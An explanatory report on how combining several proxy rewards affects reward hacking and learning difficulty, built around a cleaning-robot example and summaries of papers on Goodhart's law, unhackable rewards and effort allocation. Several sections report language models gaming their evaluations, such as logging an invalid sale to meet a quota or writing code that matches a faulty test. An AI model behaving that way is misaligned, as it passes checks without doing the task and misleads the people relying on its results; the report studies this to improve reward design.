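# Training on several proxy rewards: how added metrics change reward hacking and learning difficulty

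## What does it mean to train an agent on several proxy rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts and receives a number, the *reward*, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it repeats highly rewarded behaviour more often. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Designers choose what the reward measures, but they can rarely write down everything that matters in a task, so they use measurable stand-ins, or *proxies*, often several at once. A language model might earn points for a correct answer, for the required format and for brevity. Each proxy affects both what the agent learns to do and how long it takes to learn.

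### The cleaning robot

Take a robot that cleans an office at night. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the robot stands, where the dirt and the furniture are, how full the bin is. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward or starting the vacuum. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes that rule. The *return* of one night adds up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that follow the robot's actions, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

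G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy π is the average return over the runs that the policy produces. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write this value as J(π) in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A learning algorithm searches for policies with a higher J.

Suppose the designers care about dirt, time and breakages, and (leaving the discount aside) they score a night like this:

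score = grams of dirt collected − 0.1 × minutes taken − 20 × objects broken

A robot that collects 40 grams in an hour and breaks nothing earns 34 points. Knocking over a vase to save ten minutes would gain one point and lose twenty, so the breakage term discourages that shortcut. But the robot can still raise its score by emptying its bin onto the floor twice and vacuuming up the same dirt each time. It then records 120 grams in, say, 90 minutes and earns 111 points, although the office is no cleaner and the robot has made noise for an extra half hour.

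The *true reward* is the score that would rank behaviours as the designers would. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which made the office-cleaning robot a standard example, described it as how happy a user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend those hours after every training run. A *proxy reward*, or metric, is a measurable score that replaces the true reward, alone or with other metrics. Grams, minutes and breakages are three proxies, and the formula turns them into one *combined reward*. The *coverage* of a set of metrics is the share of the things the designers care about that at least one metric measures. In this example, no metric measures noise, so it is outside the set's coverage.

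Language models raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples of objectives that require careful human checking. OpenAI therefore trains a second model to predict human preferences and uses its predictions as an objective that is easier to measure.

### When the score and the goal part ways

The trick with the bin is an example of *reward hacking*, which here means gaining proxy reward while true reward falls. Amodei and colleagues described several others. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its vision, and one rewarded for cleaning messes can make new ones. A milder problem is *over-optimisation*, which means training past the point where increasing proxy reward also increases true reward, as when the robot keeps scrubbing a floor that is already clean.

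Researchers define reward hacking differently. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, whether or not anything gets worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than an ordinary reference policy, such as typical human driving. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) focuses on cases where optimising the proxy improves behaviour up to a threshold and then makes it worse. This could easily happen with the robot, since it would have to learn to find and pick up dirt before it could gain reward by spilling it.

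The law in that title comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when people start using it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, and the robot can illustrate each.

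- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise. The best-scoring robot of a hundred probably had a dust sensor that read a little high.
- **Extremal:** the proxy and the goal go together in the ordinary range and separate outside it. Cleaner offices may use more bleach, up to a point, and a robot that maximises bleach goes well past it.
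- **Causal:** an intervention raises the proxy without acting on the goal at all. The robot pours the bleach down the drain.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led some people to breed cobras.

Only the regressional effect is unavoidable with an inexact metric. The other mechanisms depend on how far the optimisation goes and which actions the agent can take. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse only the case of a single metric, though they remark in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics.

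The same problem occurs in language models as well as toy robots. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something its users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a programming problem includes a test that expects a wrong output, so the model can pass every test only by writing code that produces that output. They compared four pairs of models with public weights, each made up of an earlier model and a later one trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code. In all four pairs, the later model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

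Part of that rise may reflect ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough into the more complicated tasks to cheat at them. Raising reasoning effort at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models compared exploited more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

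### Using more than one metric

If one metric has a loophole, designers can add another that does not share it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested combining rewards because a combination may be harder to hack than any single reward. They cautioned that some bad behaviours affect all the rewards together. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded using both a camera and a dust sensor could hide dirt under a rug, where neither would detect it.

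Designers combine metrics in four main ways, which behave quite differently under training:

- A **weighted sum** multiplies each score by a fixed number and adds the results, as in the robot's formula.
- A **minimum** counts only the lowest of the scores.
- A **gate** pays out the other scores only if one check passes, for instance that nothing is broken.
- A **constraint** maximises one score while holding another within a limit, such as a finishing time of six in the morning.

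Whichever rule the designers choose, an added metric can distinguish outcomes that the old score treated as the same, provide new information about the goal, or guide the agent's learning. A metric that does one of these well may do another badly.

*Expressiveness* is how many different outcomes, and which rankings of policies, a metric or set of metrics can tell apart. Skalse and colleagues give a small case with a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. It has eight possible policies, and the owner values the rooms equally. A metric that pays one point for the attic alone sorts the eight policies into two groups. It also ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, when the owner would rather have the two rooms. Add a point for the bedroom and that reversal goes away, along with every other strict reversal, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. (The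 formal name for a pair of rewards without such reversals is *unhackable*.)

*Informativeness about the goal* is how much knowing a metric's score reduces uncertainty about the true reward. A thermometer on the robot that reads to a hundredth of a degree distinguishes many outcomes but is nearly useless as evidence of cleanliness. Informativeness also depends on what the agent is doing. For example, the amount of bleach used is decent evidence of cleaning until the robot starts pouring bleach away.

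*Learning signal* is how clearly a reward shows a learner, from its current policy, which changes in behaviour are improvements. Suppose an inspector visits every morning and passes the office only if all the floors are clean and nothing is broken. This check is faithful to the goal, but it gives a beginner little to learn from. If an untrained robot passes one night in a thousand, and the algorithm updates the policy after every batch of 64 nights, about 94 batches in 100 will contain no pass. Every run in those batches scores zero, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer one run to another. The same check gives a strong learning signal to a robot that already passes half the time. If the reward is grams of dirt instead, nearly every run gets a different score, so a beginner improves from the first evening, but it eventually learns to overturn the bin.

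Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They use *reward variance*, which measures how spread out the scores are over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. For a pass/fail check with pass probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for the beginner robot and 0.25 for the one that passes half the time. They showed that as the variance shrinks, the time a model needs to gain a fixed amount of reward, proxy or true, grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, however accurately the reward ranks the outputs.

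The experiments used a strong preference-predicting model as the true reward. One proxy was a copy of this model that ranked every output identically but compressed the scores to a variance of 0.111. Another proxy ranked only 66% of the language model's own output pairs correctly, but its variance was 0.630. Over six passes through the training prompts, the perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. Accuracy still mattered, because under longer training on a proxy the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate test of four public reward models, an inaccurate one with the highest variance produced the largest proxy gains, without a matching gain in true reward. Higher variance speeds up training towards whatever outputs the proxy scores highly.

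There is no agreed vocabulary for these distinctions. This report uses "informativeness" for what a score reveals about the goal and "learning signal" for what it offers a particular learner. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward informative to the extent that it improves the agent's current policy, which this report would call learning signal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a thesis, uses "informative" in much the same way and adds that informativeness is hard to quantify. Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, avoid the ambiguity by using separate metrics. Pass-fail tests define the goal, and graded "indicative" tests guide the learner. The pass-fail tests take precedence when the method compares two runs.

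### Learning difficulty

*Learning difficulty* is the number of samples or updates an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, so it depends on which reward is measured. With the original formula, the robot may raise its proxy reward quickly but never learn to clean under the desks. Suppose the designers add a camera that photographs the floor at the start of the night, and they give credit only for dirt from patches that look dirty in the photograph, once per patch. Emptying the bin no longer earns reward. Early scores drop and the proxy reward rises more slowly, which makes the added metric look like a mistake if only proxy reward is charted. But if a way to beat the camera is harder to discover than cleaning, cleaning becomes the easiest way to earn reward.

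That condition matters because slowing an exploit down does not necessarily prevent it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems that included a hint that served as a loophole. When the hint was direct, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Hints that took one, two or three hops to use required progressively more training steps. The model still ended near the maximum reward with every version, as one would expect if even the most roundabout hint remained easier to exploit than the mathematics was to solve.

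Tests on trained models gave similar results. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step tasks with tools, in a standard version and a hard version that offered the same exploits. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. No model exploited less on the hard version, and the exploit rate of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which exploited most often, rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Wordle and two sliding and stacking puzzles, though with only ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty. Thaman also tried making the exploits harder, with stricter checks and less access to files that the task did not require. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). These experiments do not directly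 measure training speed, but they suggest that an extra metric can increase reward hacking if it makes the honest solution longer without making the shortcut harder.

In reinforcement learning on coding problems, *SimHack* (2026) found that more attempts per problem can also make hacking start earlier, since a rare exploit is more likely to be found and rewarded. Hacking started earlier when training moved from easy problems to difficult ones than it did under many other orderings. The suggested explanation is that this ordering concentrates the difficult problems late in training, and correct solutions to them are so rare that they compete only weakly with an exploit the model has already found.

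## Which goals can a set of reward metrics express?

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that reward metrics can describe any goal. Its *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 2004, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must write a reward that gets a learning agent, Bob, to do it. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

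- **A set of acceptable policies.** Either of two cleaning routes will do, and nothing else will.
- **An ordering of policies.** Some policies are excellent, some are tolerable and some are forbidden. The ordering can be partial, so Alice need not compare every pair.
- **An ordering of trajectories**, that is, of particular runs. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

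A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the highest value and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may have different values as long as each beats every unacceptable one. A reward expresses an ordering of policies if their values fall in the same order, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do. Abel and colleagues consider only *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and they leave aside how quickly the agent would learn. They proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

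### A task that no single reward expresses

The reason is easiest to see with *visit counts*, also known as occupancy measures. A policy's visit count for a given state and action is the average number of times it takes that action in that state, with later occasions discounted in the same way as later rewards:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Multiply each count by the reward for that state and action, add up the products, and the result is the policy's value:

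J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The value is therefore *linear* in the visit counts. One more visit adds the same amount whatever else the policy does.

Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen, and can vacuum or mop in each room. The owner wants one room mopped and the other vacuumed, but doesn't mind which. Mopping both would leave no dry floor to walk on, and mopping neither would leave the stains. With a discount factor of 0.9, the kitchen visits have a total weight of 5.26 and the hall visits 4.74.

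| Policy (kitchen, hall) | Acceptable? | Kitchen vacuumed | Kitchen mopped | Hall vacuumed | Hall mopped | Total mopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum, mop | Yes | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Mop, vacuum | Yes | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 |
| Vacuum, vacuum | No | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Mop, mop | No | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 10 |

Across the four room-and-tool combinations, the visit counts of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26, 5.26, 4.74 and 4.74, and those of the two unacceptable policies add up to the same totals. So whatever rewards the owner chooses, both pairs of policies have the same total value, and the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give this task in abstract form, with two states and two actions, and report that no choice of discount or of transitions between the states makes it expressible.

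The same problem can arise with language models. Suppose the designers want a model to pick either British or American spelling and use it in every conversation. A reward computed on one conversation at a time cannot rank both consistent policies above policies that switch spelling between conversations.

Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a suitable reward. In nearly every setting some sets had none, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Some tasks also have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them.

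Some of these goals may not be reasonable to want. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and few designers would want to express that. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which revisits these examples, treats preferences between policies as preferences between the outcomes they produce, and these two policies produce the same outcomes.

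The wet floors are a more serious case. Choosing between the acceptable policies by coin toss gives the same average visit counts as choosing between the unacceptable ones that way, but only the first guarantees a dry floor. The reward cannot capture this difference because the state does not record what the robot did in the previous room. If the owner adds that record to the state and gives a point whenever the robot does the opposite of what it did in the previous room, a single reward is enough. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar two-state environment in which a *reward machine*, which attaches a small memory to the reward, produces an ordering that no Markov reward can. Designers who cannot express a goal may therefore need a better description of the situation more than another metric.

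### Using several rewards as thresholds

A second metric can also solve the wet-floor problem if the designer combines it with the first in the right way. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) counts a policy as acceptable when its value under each of several rewards reaches a set minimum. For this task, one reward gives a point for every mopping, and its total must be at least 2. The other subtracts a point for every mopping, and its total must be at least −8. A policy therefore passes if its total mopping is between 2 and 8, and the last column of the table shows that only the acceptable policies do.

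The extra reward is the original one with its sign changed, so it contains no new information about the office. The gain comes entirely from the thresholds. A weighted sum of the two rewards would give some fixed amount per mopping. Mopping everything scores highest if that amount is positive, vacuuming everything does if it is negative, and all the policies tie if it is zero.

Miura's general results come from treating each policy's visit counts as a point in space. A reward with a threshold makes a flat cut through this space and keeps the points on one side. One cut can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The wet-floor task fails this test because the point halfway between its acceptable policies is also halfway between its unacceptable ones. Several cuts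 can separate the policies exactly when no single unacceptable policy has the same visit counts as a mixture of acceptable ones, which is a weaker condition. The designer then never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

*Deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state, meet this weaker condition automatically, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. But a robot with ten states and three actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies, so the upper limit on the number of rewards can be very large, although one cut often removes many policies at once. The guarantee also covers only the policies on the designer's list. For example, a robot that tosses a coin in every room has an average mopping total of 5, which satisfies both thresholds, yet it treats two successive rooms the same way half the time.

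### When several rewards collapse into one

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the opposite question of when a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking of policies as a rule based on their values on several reward metrics. They proved that this is possible only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those values. A single reward that reproduces the ranking cannot distinguish two policies that have the same value on every metric. Because values are linear in visit counts, such a reward must be a weighted sum of the metrics. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining a group's preferences into one.

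Skalse and Abate worked out what this means for four common rules. Each has exceptions, but only in trivial cases.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | By the first metric, using later ones to break ties | Every metric is constant or ranks policies the same way as the others, or exactly the opposite way |
| Minimum | By the lowest of the metrics' values | One metric is never higher than any other |
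| Threshold count | By how many metrics reach their targets | No policy changes whether any metric reaches its target |
| Constraint | By one metric until it reaches a target, then by another | Both metrics rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the target, or every policy meets it |

A single Markov reward can't express the minimum rule. Suppose that at each step an agent can earn a point on one of two metrics. To raise the lower total, it has to know which metric is behind, and that depends on its earlier choices. But a Markov reward always has a best policy that doesn't depend on the past.

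These results apply to rules that compare *average* values. In much language-model training, however, designers score each finished answer and can combine its scores before averaging. The minimum of an answer's accuracy and clarity scores is a single number, so it can serve as an ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer can transform returns freely in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one possible history, but they object that this usually requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Their objection is weaker for text, since a model's state already includes everything written so far. A per-answer reward still cannot express a goal about the whole collection of answers, such as keeping refusals below 5% or using one spelling convention throughout.

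Priority order matters most when one of the goals is safety. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a designer who thinks that any chance of a catastrophe, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. No finite penalty can represent this preference. If the penalty for a catastrophe is a million points, a one-in-a-billion chance of one lowers the expected reward by only 0.001 points, and a cleaning robot that gets more than that for a gram of dirt would accept the risk to collect one more gram. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, under some standard assumptions about rational preference, representing the designer's preferences requires a two-part reward. The agent compares plans on safety first and uses the other part only to choose between equally safe plans.

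Few designers hold this view literally, and a robot that followed it strictly might never clean anything. Almost any two real plans differ slightly in risk, so the cleaning score would rarely affect the choice. If the designer is choosing from a fixed, finite list of policies, a large enough penalty reproduces the priority order, because the list has a smallest non-zero difference in risk and the penalty can make that difference outweigh any gain in cleaning score. The impossibility depends on having policies with arbitrarily small risk.

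### Proxies that never contradict the goal

Perhaps a proxy does not need to express the whole goal. It could ignore some distinctions and still be safe, provided that it never prefers the worse of two policies. This is the property that Skalse and colleagues defined as unhackability. Formally, two rewards R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

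J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are *unhackable* if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, though one may treat two policies as equal when the other separates them. Two rewards are unhackable in an uninteresting way if one is *trivial*, giving every policy the same value, or if they are *equivalent*, ranking all the policies identically. Designers would like a simpler proxy that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

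In the three-room example, rewarding the robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom never reverses its owner's ranking of deterministic policies, but it can when the robot randomises. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner, who values the rooms equally, prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

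Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can use any *stochastic* policy, meaning one that chooses actions with set probabilities, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that all states are reachable, and that rewards are Markov. It assumes nothing else about how the environment works.

The proof is geometric. If a policy gives every action nonzero probability, the designer can nudge its visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Because value is linear in visit counts, the points that R₁ values the same as this policy form a flat surface, and so do the points for R₂. If the two surfaces cross, a small step can land above one and below the other, so the rewards disagree about whether the step was an improvement. They can avoid this only if the surfaces coincide. By linearity,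 the surfaces then coincide everywhere, so the rewards agree on every comparison.

Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still holds if we consider only policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using gradients. It shows that two rewards are hackable whenever some small change to a policy raises its value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

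### A weighted sum is still one proxy

Adding metrics to a weighted sum does not escape this theorem. If the combined reward is R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ, each policy's combined value is

J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₖJₖ(π)

A weighted sum of Markov reward metrics is itself a single Markov reward, however many metrics it includes. Unless this reward is trivial, it must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does to avoid conflicting with it on some pair of policies. Even if the metrics cover everything the designer cares about, their weights must also be right.

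The three-room robot shows how demanding this is. If the designers add the kitchen to the proxy but give it a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, cleaning the attic on 95% of days earns a proxy reward of 0.95, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0.9. The owner would rather have the kitchen cleaned every day, so the proxy is hackable.

The proxy with a kitchen weight of 0.9 is still much better than the one with no kitchen weight. With no weight, a policy change could raise the proxy slightly and lose the owner nearly a whole room per day. With a weight of 0.9, no change that raises the proxy can lose more than a tenth of a room. The definition treats both proxies alike because it depends only on whether a contradiction exists, but the size of the contradiction is usually what matters to a designer deciding whether to add a metric.

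Taking a minimum does not avoid contradictions in general. For example, the minimum ranks policies by accuracy alone when accuracy is the lowest-scoring metric for all of them. If that group of policies leaves room for small changes in every direction, the original theorem applies there, and avoiding contradictions would require accuracy alone to be equivalent to the true reward. A gate or minimum computed separately for each finished answer is still a single reward. These rules can express goals that a weighted sum cannot, but a designer has to choose a rule that matches the goal.

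### Restricting the set of policies

The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. Changing the true reward gradually into its opposite produces such a proxy along the way. Some comparison between policies must eventually flip, and the two policies tie just before it does. At the first such tie, the changed reward gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse any ranking.

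*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a gap in this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. For example, three policies might be identical except that they mop the kitchen on 0%, 50% or 100% of visits. Any non-trivial reward ranks them in that order or in reverse, so it must either be equivalent to the true reward or contradict it.

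The exception has little practical use. The proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the designers do not have, and it gives no reason to think that the metrics they do have are unhackable. The proxy may also simplify the true reward very little. Skalse and colleagues checked an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of those policies, and in each of the 12 only one particular pair can be tied without making the reward trivial. The exception also requires a finite set of policies, and most trained agents are not limited to one. A language model samples each word from a probability distribution, and training adjusts the probabilities over a continuous range.

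A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition counts every reversal, including ones that training would almost never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that could solve climate change but is learning to wash dishes. A dishwashing reward would rank solving climate change too low, but the agent is very unlikely to find that policy. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small losses of true reward or account for how likely training is to reach each policy.

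*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies*, whose benchmark is an ordinary reference policy, and proves that its corrected proxies are not hackable under it. The three-room robot also passes this test when the kitchen has a weight of 0.9, because the policy with the highest proxy score cleans all three rooms every day, which is what the owner wants most.

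## What happens to the parts of the goal that no metric covers?

A proxy that leaves out part of the goal will rank some policies wrongly, but we can't tell from this alone what training will do to the missing part. If the office robot earns reward only for clean floors, it might keep cleaning the kitchen as before, or it might stop so that it can spend more time on the floors. This depends on whether work on the measured parts takes time or other resources away from the rest. Economists have studied the same question in employees' pay.

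### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this pay to make teachers work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that tests measure.

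In the model, an employer (the *principal*) hires a worker (the *agent*), who chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees only measurements of some tasks and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the bonus for one more unit equals the cost of producing it.

Suppose the employer can measure task 1 exactly and cannot measure task 2 at all, though the worker does some of it anyway. The best bonus rate for task 1 is then

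α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are how much extra work on task 1 and task 2, respectively, raises the cost of the next unit of task 2. The worker drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units of task 2 for each additional unit of task 1. So the best bonus equals the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

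A metric harms the unmeasured parts of a job only when they compete with the measured parts. If doing one task makes the other neither easier nor harder, the displacement is zero and the employer can set the bonus for task 1 as though task 2 did not exist. If doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be higher than B₁.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result concerns tasks that compete completely for a worker's attention. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and a careless job is worth nothing. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and divide it between punctuality and care as the homeowner asks. But even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes the contractor attend only to punctuality. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, no matter how well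 the homeowner can measure the finishing date.

An untrained robot would learn nothing from a constant reward, the equivalent of a fixed wage, so this advice suits agents that already do the job reasonably well, such as a language model before its final training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Designers could do the same by training a separate model for each group of tasks.

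### Dividing a fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted this model to AI systems. They assume that task quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and that all effort comes from one fixed budget. They add a fifth assumption for agents that use tools. They think no one who works on alignment should deny any of these assumptions.

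Each dimension's quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The true value is a weighted sum of the qualities, in which dimension i has weight wᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximising the same sum with different weights:

- covered dimension: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- uncovered dimension: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight the reward gives to the dimension, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward, rather than the true goal, drives behaviour.

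Wang and Huang proved that the agent puts less effort into every uncovered dimension than it would if it followed the true goal alone, provided that every dimension gets some effort in both cases. To see why, suppose an uncovered dimension got at least its ideal effort. Another unit of effort there would be worth no more than under the ideal plan. The agent also discounts that dimension more heavily than any covered one, so to balance the returns it would have to raise every covered dimension above its ideal level, and the total effort would exceed the budget.

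Suppose the office robot has nine hours a night to divide between the floors, the desks and the kitchen, which matter equally. The cleanliness of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. The robot gives equal weight to the reward and the true goal, and every metric has a reward weight of 1, so an area with a metric has an effective weight of 1 and an area without one has 0.5. Because of the square roots, the robot divides its time in proportion to the squares of these weights. If only the floors have a metric, the squares are 1 for the floors and 0.25 for each of the other areas, so the robot spends 6 hours on the floors and 1.5 hours each on the desks and the kitchen.

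| Metrics | Floors (hours) | Desks | Kitchen | Worthless activity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | 5.20 |
| Floors | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | 4.90 |
| Floors, desks | 4 | 4 | 1 | – | 5.00 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | 5.20 |
| Floors, worthless activity | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.79 |

Adding the desk metric raises the total value from 4.90 to 5.00, even though the kitchen gets half an hour less cleaning. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the owner wants from the kitchen. If the kitchen needs at least 1.2 hours of cleaning to pass a hygiene inspection, adding the metric makes it fail an inspection it would otherwise have passed. Wang and Huang's weighted sum cannot represent such a requirement, because enough extra desk cleaning can always make up for a dirty kitchen.

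The last row extends their model, which assumes that every dimension has some true value, to a metric that has none. Suppose the designers reward the robot for distance driven along the corridor, which the owner does not care about, and give this metric a reward weight of 2, which makes its effective weight 1. The robot spends 3.6 hours driving up and down, and the true value falls to 3.79. With a reward weight of 1, the true value would still fall, but only to 4.54.

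The first row assumes that the robot already knows how to clean and cares about the right things in the right proportions, so it isn't an argument for having no metrics. The model describes how an agent divides its effort and doesn't include learning.

### When does an added metric take effort from the rest?

The kitchen loses time in this example because the robot has a fixed nine hours to divide among its tasks. If it could work without a time limit, at a constant penalty per hour, adding the desk metric would raise its desk time from 1.5 hours to 6 and leave the other two times unchanged at 6 and 1.5 hours. With both metrics in place, a fixed night of 10.8 hours would also be long enough for the kitchen to pass its inspection.

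Wang and Huang defend the fixed budget by pointing out that all computation is finite. That is true, but their argument also requires the limit to be binding and shared across the dimensions. A language model that learns to put its answer in a box uses a few more words, and it is hard to see what else it must give up.

The result also depends on how the designers weight the new metric. In the table, the desk metric adds its own weight to the total reward. If the designers instead split the existing weight equally between floors and desks, the effective weights become 0.75 for floors, 0.75 for desks and 0.5 for the kitchen. The robot then spends 3.68 hours on each covered area and 1.64 in the kitchen, for a true value of 5.12. The kitchen gets more time than it did with one metric, and it passes the inspection. In this model, the kitchen loses time because of the extra reward weight, which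 designers can avoid when they add a metric.

Another assumption is that work on one dimension does nothing for the others. Wang and Huang accept that it may help, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, and they expect such spillovers to reduce the neglect without removing it. The robot example agrees, but whether adding the desk metric helps the kitchen depends on the size of the spillover. If half of the desk time also counts towards the kitchen, say because clearing the desks includes washing the cups, adding the metric raises the kitchen's effective time from 1.90 hours to 2.91, still below the 3.35 it would get under the true goal alone. If only a fifth counts, adding the metric lowers the kitchen's effective time from 1.44 hours to 1.08.

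Real quality dimensions seem to interact. *MedTextWeaver* (2026), which studies a system that edits medical texts, varied the mix of feedback on correctness and readability while keeping the total at 200 records. Feedback on one dimension sometimes helped another, but adding more evaluations could make some dimensions worse. That experiment concerns feedback to an editing system, so it is only indirect evidence about reward training.

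*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which language models were trained to produce process models under several reward weightings of three kinds of quality. In Wang and Huang's model, raising a dimension's reward weight always raises the effort it gets, but in these experiments, emphasising one kind of quality sometimes lowered it. In one language model, emphasising semantic quality lowered it by 0.027 relative to the baseline reward, and emphasising pragmatic quality lowered pragmatic quality by 0.120. In Qwen, another language model, emphasising semantic quality lowered it by 0.019 and raised pragmatic quality by 0.038.

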